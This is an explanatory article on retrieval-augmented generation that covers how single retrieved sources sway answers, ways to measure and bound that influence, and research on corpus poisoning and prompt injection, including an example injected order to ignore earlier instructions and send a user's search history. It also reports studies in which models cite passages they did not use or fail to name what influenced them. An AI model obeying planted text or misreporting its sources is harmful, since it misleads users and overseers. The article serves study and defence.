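# Limiting how much a single retrieved source can change an AI system's answer

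## How outside text gets into an AI answer

In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, advised people to add glue to pizza sauce. The advice came from an 11-year-old Reddit joke, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov recount in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026).

Like many systems, AI Overviews answers a question by fetching documents and giving them to a language model as part of its input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model on its own can draw only on its training text, which goes out of date and leaves out private files. Fetched documents fill those gaps and let the answer cite sources for its facts, but they also make other people's text part of the input. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat this as the method's central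 security problem, because someone who controls a fetched document can steer the answer without touching the model or the user's question.

### From question to answer

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the name of the highest mountain?" as a running example. We write q for the question, p₁ to pₖ for the k passages the system fetches, and r for the answer.

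Before anyone asks q, the system needs an index of its corpus, the collection of everything it can search. In a private store, the owner uploads the files and software prepares them. By the default settings in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, the software cuts each file into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each chunk shares 400 tokens with the next. It then turns every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Because of the overlap, most sentences appear in two chunks, so one document can fill several of the k places. On the web, crawlers collect the pages. Google's generative features can use a page only if it is in the ordinary search index, qualifies to appear there with a snippet, and belongs to a site that takes part in those features. None of these conditions tests whether the page is accurate,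 so a page that calls Mount Fuji the highest mountain can meet all three.

When the model receives q, it either answers or requests a search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* guide, Claude models answer questions about established facts directly and search for recent news and current prices. A web assistant may therefore answer the mountain question without searching. The distinction is not strict, though, because the guide's worked example is a search for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon, which is an established fact.

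When an AI system searches, it may send several queries, and they need not repeat the user's words. Google describes a "query fan-out" in which a question about fixing a weedy lawn sets off simultaneous searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about US home internet to two small commercial models with web search and recorded the steps between question and answer. The OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, wrote about four keyword-style queries per question. It kept 43% of the question's words and added a brand the user had not named to 28% of the queries. It also wrote new queries for every answer, so someone writing a web page can guess the topic of a search but hardly its wording.

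Next the system ranks what it has found. Older search software counted shared words, while embeddings allow a comparison by meaning. In OpenAI's example, the question is "When did we go to the moon?". A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question but has the highest similarity in meaning, 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares the most words and gets 28%. Both methods measure what a text is about, so for a question about the highest mountain, a passage naming Mount Fuji would score about the same on similarity alone as one naming Everest. Commercial rankings also use other signals. Google says that its core ranking favours high-quality content and that separate systems block spam, and Chen and Koudas found that matching text explained little of the order in which the OpenAI search tool returned pages.

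The system then keeps the top k results. OpenAI's document store returns at most 10 by default, and developers can raise the limit to 50. Academic tests commonly set k to 5 or 10. In the home-internet study, the OpenAI model consulted an average of 26 pages per question. Some systems also filter the results before the model reads them. Anthropic's basic search loads every result into the model's input, but in newer versions the model first writes and runs code that discards irrelevant results.

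What remains goes into a single text. With i for the developer's instructions (such as "answer the query using the retrieved passages") and ⊕ for placing one text after another, Xiang and colleagues write the whole step as

r = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ … ⊕ pₖ).

For the mountain question, the input might contain ten passages joined end to end, nine that mention Everest and one that names Fuji. The model writes the response r one token at a time, and a web assistant usually adds links.

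Those links are an incomplete record of the text the model received. In the study by Chen and Koudas, the OpenAI model cited 22,315 web addresses, all of which its own search had returned, so a page has to be retrieved to be cited. But the model cited only about 3 of every 26 pages the search returned. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its ranking and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. OpenAI likewise tells developers that the list of sources consulted is often longer than the list of citations. A passage about Fuji can therefore be in the input, and may affect the wording of r, without a link to it appearing under the answer.

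### Three settings

How easily a stranger's text enters this process depends on who can write to the corpus and on how many searches the system runs.

A private document store is the narrowest case. A company loads its manuals or contracts, knows what it has indexed, and limits who can add to it. Each question usually triggers one retrieval. Much of the laboratory research on RAG attacks assumes that the attacker has already placed a document in such a store. Zhang and colleagues object that this is often unrealistic for curated collections, where someone has to let the false file in.

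A web search assistant's corpus is whatever its search engine has indexed, and anyone with a website or a forum account can add to it. Google tells site owners that its AI features can draw on blogs, videos and forum discussions. Some assistants search for every question and others only for some. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) puts Perplexity's Sonar in the first group and GPT-4o with an optional search tool in the second. Anthropic says that a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison ten or more. A developer can also make the corpus more like a private one by limiting which sites the assistant searches. OpenAI accepts a list of up to 100 permitted domains, and its sample code for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide allows only five medical and public-health sites.

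A deep-research agent searches the same open web more extensively. It breaks a question into parts, issues dozens of queries, follows up on what it finds and writes a report with references. Microsoft describes a mode that opens and reads many pages and can run for several minutes. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent's many queries on a topic often lead back to the same few Reddit threads and Wikipedia entries, so the extra searching may not dilute the influence of a single page. This repetition makes planting even one comment worthwhile for an attacker.

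### Why a passage has no maximum weight

If ten passages go into the input, no rule in the model's arithmetic makes each one count for about a tenth of the answer.

To produce each new token, the model computes an attention weight for every token already in the text. (It does this many times, in parallel and in successive layers, but only one set of weights is described here.) The weights are positive and add up to one, and they set how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the calculation. Let α(t, j) be the weight on input token j when the model writes output token t. The share of passage pᵢ at step t is the sum of α(t, j) over all tokens j in pᵢ. The model recomputes this share from the text at each step, so it can be close to zero or close to one and need not equal 1/k.

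The passages also do not stay separate inside the model. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, point to causal attention, the standard arrangement in which each token draws on all the tokens before it. If the Fuji passage comes first, the model's internal representation of the Everest passages that follow already depends on it. Each token of the answer r also becomes input for the next, so a model that has begun to write "Mount Fuji" will tend to finish the sentence accordingly. Dekel and colleagues block the links between passages and find that this makes attacks less effective. Even then, every token of the answer can draw on every passage, so there is still no limit on how much a single passage can change the answer.

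A model's attention can concentrate on retrieved documents written to mislead it. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, five documents per question. They added up the attention from the answer's tokens to each document and divided the total by the document's length. With five ordinary documents, attention was spread fairly evenly. When the researchers replaced two of the five with documents written to produce a false answer, attention concentrated on those two. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) reports the same contrast for a single corrupted passage, with attention in the clean case leaning slightly towards later passages.

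Attention is only a rough measure of a passage's effect on the answer. The detector that Ren and colleagues built on these patterns also flagged attacks that had failed, so a passage can attract unusual attention without changing the answer as intended. Changing only the order of the passages shows more directly that the weight a model gives each one is not fixed. Chen and Koudas showed two models eight real sources for each of 100 questions, in eight different orders. The OpenAI model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Google's small Gemini model cited it in 57 to 59% wherever it appeared, so the effect depends on the model and is not an inherent result of joining passages into one input.

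If a system computed an answer from each of ten passages separately and averaged the probabilities, replacing one passage could move the average by at most a tenth. Some defences separate the passages for this reason. When the passages are joined into one input, a single passage can in principle raise the probability of "Mount Fuji" from almost zero to almost one. Whether it does so for a given model and question has to be tested.

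### False claims, instructions and honest mistakes

Harmful retrieved text either makes a false claim, such as that the highest mountain is Mount Fuji, or gives an order, such as to ignore all earlier instructions and send the user's search history to some address. Xiang and colleagues use both examples. Giving the model orders this way is called prompt injection, and it works when the model treats a document as a command from the user or developer. A false claim doesn't depend on that mistake, because the system told the model to answer from the passages, and a model that answers "Mount Fuji" is doing so.

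Injected instructions and false statements call for different remedies. A filter that looks for commands will not catch a false statement about a mountain, and Xu and colleagues note that detecting injected prompts does not by itself prevent corpus poisoning, the placing of false or slanted text where a system will retrieve it. In their survey, the methods act on the corpus before retrieval in 42 of the 64 papers mainly about attacks, but in only 4 of the 56 mainly about defences. The two forms can also overlap. Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to a simulated search result telling readers to "choose" an invented restaurant in Austin, which is a false recommendation phrased as an instruction.

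Retrieved text can cause harm without an attacker. Whoever posted the Reddit joke about glue was not trying to manipulate a search product that would not exist for another decade. A joke, an outdated page and a deliberate lie all pass through the same steps, and the formula for r has no term for the writer's motive. Intent still matters because someone who wants a particular answer can put more effort into getting it. They can study which pages a system fetches, write several documents where an honest mistake would produce one, and phrase them to match the question. Ordinary publishers can also phrase their pages to match users' questions. Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website and found 15.5% more citations for each standard deviation by which a page's best paragraph came closer to those questions.

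This section covers text that a system fetches when it answers a question, which is easy to confuse with text used in training. For example, the security writer Bruce Schneier used the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* for a post about a BBC reporter's invented ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists, which had turned up in chatbot answers. The answers had changed within 24 hours, which suggests that the ranking came from live search. The difference matters because a false page stops affecting answers once the system no longer fetches it, whereas a falsehood absorbed in training stays in the model's parameters until developers change them.

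Training still affects what a search brings back. Chen and Koudas asked the OpenAI model, with search switched off, which brands it would recommend for each question. With search switched on, the model included those brands in its search queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% for other brands. Of the brand mentions its answers made without prompting from the user, 46% had no cited page to support them.

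## What it means for one source to sway an answer

A source sways an answer if the answer would have been different without it. Researchers measure this in at least three ways, all of which start from a number that describes the answer. Let N be the set of k passages in the input. For any subset S of N, let v(S) be the probability that the model gives a particular answer, such as "Mount Everest", when it reads only the passages in S. Some researchers instead use the logarithm of that probability or a grade for the quality of the answer.

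### Removal, insertion and the Shapley value

The removal influence of passage i is the drop in v when someone deletes that passage and leaves the others in place:

removal(i) = v(N) − v(N without i).

This measure, also known as leave-one-out, takes one run of the model on the full input and one more for each of the k passages, or k + 1 runs in total. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the original answer fixed and compute its probability after each deletion, which is much faster than generating a new answer every time.

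Insertion influence concerns text that is not yet in the input. It is the largest change that any added passage d could cause:

insertion = maximum over all d of | v(N plus d) − v(N) |.

In practice, testing can't determine the insertion influence exactly, because d can be any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible passages of 100 tokens. If an attacker tries a few hundred and one of them moves v by 0.6, the insertion influence is at least 0.6. Even if all of them fail, a stronger passage may still exist.

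The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a payoff among players. Here the players are passages, which join an empty input one at a time in random order. Each arrival changes v by some amount, and a passage's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. As a sum over the subsets S that leave out passage i, this is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S plus i) − v(S) ].

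The values of all the passages add up to v(N) − v(∅), the total effect of retrieval. The rule also gives equal credit to interchangeable passages and none to a passage that never changes anything (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025, *MaxShapley*). The drawback is that an exact calculation needs v for all 2ᵏ subsets of k passages. That takes 32 runs for five passages, 1,024 for ten, and about 67 million for 26, the average number of pages that the OpenAI model consulted in Chen and Koudas's study.

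### Two passages that say the same thing

Suppose a user asks which day a clinic is closed, and the system retrieves three passages. Passage A, from the clinic's website, gives Tuesday. Passage B, from a business directory, also gives Tuesday. Passage C describes the car park. The model has no memory of this clinic, so it always answers "Tuesday" if it reads A or B, and never otherwise. Then v is 1 for every subset that contains A or B, and 0 for the other two subsets.

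If we delete A, the model still has B and v stays at 1, so the removal influence of A is zero. The same is true of B. The Shapley value averages A's contribution over the six possible orders of the sources. A arrives before B in three of them (ABC, ACB and CAB) and raises v from 0 to 1 each time. In the other three it arrives after B and changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 3/6.

| Passage | Removal influence | Shapley value |
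|---|---|---|
| A (Tuesday) | 0 | 1/2 |
| B (Tuesday) | 0 | 1/2 |
| C (car park) | 0 | 0 |

No passage had any influence by the removal measure, although the whole answer came from the passages. Deleting A and B together would reveal the dependence, but someone would first have to notice that they repeat each other.

Suppose an attacker adds passage D, a false notice that the closing day has moved to Thursday. One model gives the day that appears in most passages, so it still answers "Tuesday". Another follows any passage that looks like an update, so it switches to "Thursday". The two models behave identically on all eight subsets of A, B and C, so their removal influences and Shapley values for these passages are also identical. Yet D changes v by 0 in the first model and by 1 in the second. Therefore, no calculation on the passages already in the input can limit how much a new passage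 could change the answer.

Averages over ordinary documents have the same limitation. Liu and colleagues found that a document's measured influence shrinks as the input grows, with an elasticity of −0.68, so doubling the number of documents cuts each one's influence by about 38%. A document written to dominate the others need not follow that trend.

### Cheaper estimates

Testing every subset is rarely practical, so several methods estimate influence from fewer runs. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes random subsets of the input's sentences and records how the probability of the original answer changes. It then fits a linear model in which each sentence adds a fixed amount, its influence score, to the log-odds of the answer. The fitting procedure pushes most scores to zero, which is appropriate because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one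 example, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences. In tests with planted prompt injections, the method ranked the planted text as the most influential more than 95% of the time.

Running the deletions on a smaller stand-in model takes even less compute, but *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that the scores match the real model's less closely as the stand-in gets smaller.

A linear model can't represent duplicates exactly. In the clinic example, a straight-line fit to the probabilities gives A and B a weight of 0.5 each on top of a baseline of 0.25. This correctly splits the credit evenly, but it predicts a probability of 0.75 with one copy present and 1.25 with both, when the true value is 1 in each case. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) says that linear models still often predict the effects of deletions well, but that each model applies only to the example it was fitted on.

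Patel and colleagues developed a method for paying publishers for their part in an answer. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the sum, over all points, of the best support score in the set. Because value is defined this way, sorting the scores is enough to compute exact Shapley values. For example, if A supports "Tuesday" with a score of 1.0 and B with 0.6, the first 0.6 is split equally between them and the remaining 0.4 goes to A, so A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. On one set of 100 questions with six sources each, the method's top sources matched human labels closely (an overlap of 0.88 out of 1), and it used 5.4% of the tokens that the full calculation needed. However, the method never reruns the model that wrote the answer. A source still gets credit for supporting a point the model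 could have made without it, so the method measures support rather than influence as defined above.

Measuring a source's influence is harder in deep-research agents, because deleting a page can change what the agent searches for next. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted each document an agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the search. It scored each deletion by the damage to the final answer, the quality of the next query and the number of extra turns. Over 23,322 deletions, this score was almost uncorrelated with a standard measure of the document's usefulness in single-step retrieval (rank correlation −0.026). An agent's final text therefore doesn't reliably show which pages shaped it.

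### Citations

A citation under an answer suggests that the model took the claim from the cited page. Most citation checks test only whether the page supports the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the page supports the claim and also helped cause the model to make it. A model might instead answer from memory and then look for a page that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalisation.

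The claim that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised comes from their paper. The researchers tested one model, Cohere's Command R+, on questions from Google users, with five Wikipedia passages per question. They took a short phrase from a cited statement, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different passage, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it had previously judged that passage relevant but not cited it, and in 12% of cases when the passage was random.

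The 57% figure is the success rate of a planted phrase among cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The experiment also did not observe whether the model had answered from memory. The model could have read the right passage, written the answer from it and then chosen a citation by matching words. The result does show that a citation can move to a passage that contributed nothing to the answer.

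Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and counted every case. The model cited the doctored passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 3% on a set drawn from the web. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the episode instead. They also showed why such tests need a control. Passages that an answer already cited for another sentence kept a citation 79% to 90% of the time after planting, but the figure without planting was 100%, so the high rate alone does not show that planting attracted citations.

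In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether models were answering from memory. They changed a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, it was relying on memory. Across six open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result. The four larger models cited a source for 89% to 100% of these claims from memory, about the same rate as for claims taken from the passages.

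In 84% to 99% of cases the model repeated the altered value, and these cases matter more to anyone worried about false documents. The largest Qwen model often did so in answers that also included a warning that the source looked wrong. Models repeated plausible false values most often. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the original date 4.6% of the time when the false one was two to five years away, and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. Abbas and colleagues changed every copy of the fact, though, so these figures measure the passages' combined influence, not the influence of one source when others disagree.

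### Relevance, attention and truth

A passage can be highly relevant to a question and still have no effect on the answer. Liu and colleagues found that relevance scores were nearly perfect at telling useful documents from documents about other subjects, but no better than chance when the alternatives were on the same subject and did not contain the answer. Their deletion test still worked in that case. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) estimated Shapley values for each retrieved document and found that models tended to use a document heavily or hardly at all. For more than 70% of questions in some set-ups, the documents the models used did not match the search ranking.

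Attention weights track influence more closely in some models than in others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ranking sentences by average attention worked almost as well as their own method for Llama-3-8B, but poorly for Phi-3-mini, another small model.

Whether a passage influences an answer doesn't depend on whether the passage is true. A correct passage about Everest has no removal influence if the model would have named Everest anyway. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-8B suggested answers to trivia questions. Correct suggestions fixed 77% of the answers it would have got wrong, and wrong suggestions made it miss 19% of the questions it would have got right. A rule that reduced either kind of influence would probably reduce the other too.

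### Finding the influential document, or asking the model

The Influence Score, from Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, is based on how consistent a model's answers are. The model answers the same question several times, and software measures how much the answers differ in meaning. This spread, H, is low when they agree. The score of passage i is

IS(i) = H(all k passages) − H(passage i alone).

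The researchers say the score takes 2k + 1 queries for k passages, or 11 for five, and estimating each H takes several answers. To test the score, they replaced one of five documents with a false one and collected 3,000 wrong answers. The false document had the highest score in 86% of them and was always in the top three. Random guessing would have put it first 20% of the time. Asking the model which document it had mainly used was right in 73% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and question set, and the score was right one to seven percentage points more often.

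The formula makes the result less general than it looks. H(all k passages) is the same for every passage, so the ranking depends only on how consistent the answers are when the model reads each passage alone. In the clinic example, A alone always yields "Tuesday" and the false notice D alone always yields "Thursday", so they would tie for first place whichever day the full answer gave. A planted document usually states its answer outright, while each genuine article in one of the three question sets holds only part of the answer. This difference may explain some of the success. The test also covered only answers already known to be wrong, so it doesn't measure how often the score would flag a sound document.

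Zhou and colleagues tried to make the model report what influenced it. They count a piece of information as influential if the model gives the answer it points to, but gives that answer in at most one of four reruns without the information. They count it as non-influential if the answer appears in three or four of the reruns, or if the model did not follow the information. They exclude cases where the answer appears in exactly two reruns because these are ambiguous. Repeating the run guards against ordinary variation between runs.

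In the first test, eleven leading models answered 1,708 questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and had to end each response with a line naming whatever they had relied on. Nine of the eleven named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%. GPT-5.5 named it in 55% of such cases, but also named 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

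Their training method, CREDIT, starts from a model's own responses. The researchers rerun each question without the added information, correct the response's final line to match the reruns, and fine-tune the model on the result. They used four kinds of added information, including retrieved passages. On user suggestions, training raised the balanced accuracy of four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90, where 0.50 is chance. On passages arguing for a wrong answer to a science question, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. With two conflicting pieces of information, accuracy reached only 0.75 to 0.79.

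CREDIT makes influence visible without reducing it, and it misses the same cases as the removal test. In the clinic example, deleting A or B alone leaves the answer unchanged, so under the definition, a perfectly trained model would report that it had relied on neither.

### Sensitivity and breakdown point

To limit influence in advance, we need to know the worst that bad data can do. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some data are wrong, measures this in two ways. Sensitivity is the largest change that one data point can cause. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push the estimate to any value.

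Suppose five web pages give the price of a repair as 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 dollars. The mean and the median are both 12. If someone changes the 14 to 1,014, the mean rises to 212 but the median stays at 12. If there is no limit on the false price, one page can move the mean by any amount, so the mean's breakdown point is one in five. One false price can shift the median no further than 11 or 13, and two can shift it no further than 10 or 14. An attacker needs three false prices to set the median freely, so its breakdown point is three in five.

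The median is not always the safer choice. If every price must lie between 0 and 100, replacing one of five can move the mean by at most 100/5 = 20, whatever the other prices are. The median has no such guarantee. If the prices are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, changing a single 0 to 100 moves the median from 0 to 100. The mean of bounded numbers therefore has low sensitivity even though a small share of bad data always shifts it a little, while the median ignores a minority of bad data unless the good data are nearly evenly split. (Differential privacy, a method covered later, also starts from sensitivity.)

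Averaging the probabilities from separately read passages has the low sensitivity of a bounded mean. Taking a vote is more like taking the median, because its protection depends on how close the vote is, which varies by question. If the vote among five passages is four to one for Tuesday, changing one vote leaves Tuesday ahead, but if it is three to two, one change can reverse the result.

### The form of a bound

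A bound on influence is a statement about every input that an attacker could produce within some limit. Let Q(N) be a measure of the answer when the model reads the passages N. A bound then has the form

Q(N′) ≥ Q(N) − Δ for every N′ that differs from N by at most t permitted changes.

The number t has to match what an attacker can do. It usually counts documents or passages, but one source can supply several. A bound for t = 1 gives no protection against someone who places two pages among the results.

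The kinds of change an attacker can make matter as much as the number of changes. An attacker might add a passage, replace one, edit part of one or get one removed. In a system that keeps only the top k results, adding a document to the corpus can push out a good passage and change the order of the rest. A proof that covers replacing a passage in a fixed position may not cover this case if the order of passages affects the model's answer.

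Q determines what the bound protects. It could be the probability of the correct answer, a score for the quality of a long response, or 1 if the answer contains the right name and 0 otherwise. Limiting how far the correct answer's probability can fall is useful only if enough probability remains. If "Tuesday" starts at 0.9 and can lose at most 0.1, it remains the most likely answer. If it starts at 0.52 and "Thursday" has the other 0.48, the same loss can make "Thursday" more likely.

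Anyone can check such a bound for the deletion of a single passage by running the model k + 1 times, once with all k passages and once with each passage removed. Text can be added or replaced in too many ways to test, so the bound for those changes has to follow from how the system combines its passages. Xiang and colleagues prove a certificate of this kind for a system that reads each passage separately.

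## How one false document can take over an answer

A planted page that calls Mount Fuji the highest mountain does harm only if the system retrieves it and the model answers "Mount Fuji" even though its training, and probably the other passages, point to Everest. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG*.

They derived both conditions from the attacker's goal of raising the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the answer the attacker chose. A text outside the top k never reaches the model, so it can't raise that share. For the generation condition, they checked that a model gives the wrong answer when it reads only the planted text. This check is lenient because a real input usually contains genuine passages too, and the model has to adopt the false claim even after reading them.

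### Retrieval times adoption

Let R be the event that the system retrieves the planted document, and A the event that the model gives the attacker's answer. Then

P(A) = P(R) × P(A | R) + P(not R) × P(A | not R).

The last term covers questions on which the model gives that particular wrong answer without having seen the document. It is usually small, which leaves

attack success ≈ P(R) × P(A | R).

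Zou and colleagues also tested texts that met only one of the conditions, on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. A text that matched the question but made no claim reached the model every time and succeeded 3% of the time. A text built to force the wrong answer never reached the model and succeeded 2% of the time.

In *One Shot Dominance* (2025), researchers planted one document for each of 100 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of Bing queries and web passages, and GPT-4o wrote the answers. The system retrieved the planted document for 91 questions, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 84. Dividing 84 by 91 shows that the model adopted the attacker's claim about 92% of the time when the document was retrieved.

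The same researchers also tested PoisonedRAG texts, again one per question. The system retrieved the text for 93 questions, but the model gave the attacker's answer for only 25 of them, an adoption rate of 27%. The two kinds of document reached the model about equally often, so almost all of the difference in success came from how often the model adopted the attacker's answer.

A model occasionally gives the attacker's answer even when the system hasn't retrieved the attacker's document. In another version of the test, Llama 3 70B gave the attacker's answer on 69 questions, but the system had retrieved the document for only 68, so this happened at least once.

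### Why a large corpus gives little protection

Retrievers rank pages by how closely they match the question, and almost everything in a large corpus is about something else. Even among millions of pages, a planted passage has to outrank only the few genuine passages that closely match the same question.

Suppose a fraction f of the genuine passages score higher than the planted one. In a corpus of N passages, about f × N rank ahead of it, so a system that retrieves the top k passages will include it if f × N is below k. Take k = 5. If f is one in ten million, a corpus of 20 million passages holds about two that rank higher, and the system retrieves the planted one. If f is one in 100,000, even a corpus of one million holds about ten, and the system doesn't retrieve it. An attacker can't change N but can lower f through the choice of words.

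Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, measured how corpus size and a planted document's closeness to its question affect whether the document ranks in the top ten. The experiment used 3,452 questions, with one planted document for each. When the corpus grew from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the share of planted documents in the top ten fell from 86.4% to 74.2%. When Qian kept the corpus at 361,000 passages but left out the step that keeps the documents close to their questions, the share fell from 84.6% to 38.2%.

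The extra passages came from a general sample of Wikipedia, so few of them concerned the targeted questions. Adding pages on the same subjects would give a planted page more competition. As the corpus grew, the attack success rate fell from 59.8% to 41.5%, faster than the retrieval rate for planted pages. Qian tentatively attributes this to the genuine passages retrieved alongside them.

A larger corpus also does not reliably keep planted texts out of the retrieved results. In tests by Zou and colleagues, planted texts took 96% of the available places in the results from a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and 100% from one of 5.2 million. The larger corpus belongs to HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from more than one article. These questions are long and specific, which may make it easier to write texts that match them.

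A planted document doesn't have to match the question word for word. In *One Shot Dominance*, paraphrasing the questions after planting the documents changed success rates by between −6 and +5 percentage points. But a close match does leave a trace. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) found that planted texts contain an unusually high proportion of words from the question and the desired answer, because one short text has to meet both conditions.

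### When a document outweighs the model's memory

Early studies seemed to disagree about how often models adopt a false answer from a document. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time when a document contradicted it, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed such a document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the two results are compatible because the documents differed in quality. Longpre's group replaced only a name in an existing passage, while Xie's group used fluent passages that supported the false answer. A passage about Everest with the name changed to Fuji would still place the mountain in the Himalayas, and a model can detect the mismatch.

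On this account, what decides the outcome depends on the situation, or regime:

- When the model simply reads one document, the document's coherence matters most.
- When the model's own answer is also in play, for example because it has already given one, the outcome depends on how well it knows the fact.
- When the task says which source to use, that instruction matters most.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 trivia questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The contradicting document was a single confident sentence. In one condition the model read this sentence before the question, and in another it read the sentence after answering. For 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata also told the model to use its own knowledge and warned it that the document might contain errors.

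| Model | Follows the document when it comes first | Follows it after answering | Follows it when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

Once a model had given an answer, well-known facts were harder to override than obscure ones. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 95% of the most obscure third of the questions and 71% of the best-known third. For Llama, the figures were 85% and 54%. Gemini's rates were nearly the same for both groups.

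The prompt's instruction had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models did so every time. Retrieval systems usually tell the model to answer from the passages, which gives a false document an advantage regardless of how it is written.

The experiment has two limitations. Jeripity Venkata did not vary the coherence of the documents, so the explanation for the 47% and 96% figures depends on comparing the older studies. The models also answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so they often had no correct memory to override. But GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence just as often on the 279 questions it had answered correctly, doing so 98% of the time even with its earlier answer quoted in the prompt.

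Telling a model to rely on its memory works less well when a passage contradicts it plausibly than when the contradiction is absurd. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified answers that each model gave consistently, then showed it passages that agreed with the answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction might be that Mars's gravity made them, and the absurd one that a dance party did. When the prompt told GPT-5.2 to use only its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

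That is far worse than GPT-5.5 did under a similar instruction in the trivia experiment, but the models and the tests both differ. Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned of errors and the false document was one sentence long, while Sun and colleagues used full passages on questions where real sources disagree. On such questions, a model that gives the passage's answer fails to follow the instruction but is not always factually wrong.

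Memory also interfered when the task was to answer from the passage alone. On that task, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its memory. Contradictions made little difference when models only had to copy out the relevant sentence.

### True and false pages side by side

These experiments mostly used short or edited texts. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) instead collected 920 pairs of real web pages that give opposite answers to yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. The pages averaged 2,347 words. Experts had already determined the correct answer to each question from scientific evidence.

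With no page, GPT-4o answered 77.5% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 97.5% with the correct page and fell to 64.5% with the incorrect one. With both pages, it scored 94.5% if the correct page came first and 81.1% if the incorrect page came first. Adding the incorrect page to the correct one therefore lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the incorrect page came second and by 16.4 points when it came first.

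The correct answer is "no" in 73.5% of the cases, so always answering "no" would score nearly as well as GPT-4o does without documents. The prompt also told models to answer from the pages, so a model that gave the wrong answer after being shown only the incorrect page was following its instructions.

The researchers defined two failure rates, which separate too much trust in documents from too little:

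over-reliance on memory = P(wrong with the correct page | wrong with no page)

vulnerability to misleading text = P(wrong with the incorrect page | right with no page).

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had rates of 66.5% and 58.7%. Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model with further medical training, had rates of 38.3% and 31.9%. So a model can become both harder to mislead and easier to correct, at least within one subject. Simply reducing the weight of every document would not achieve this.

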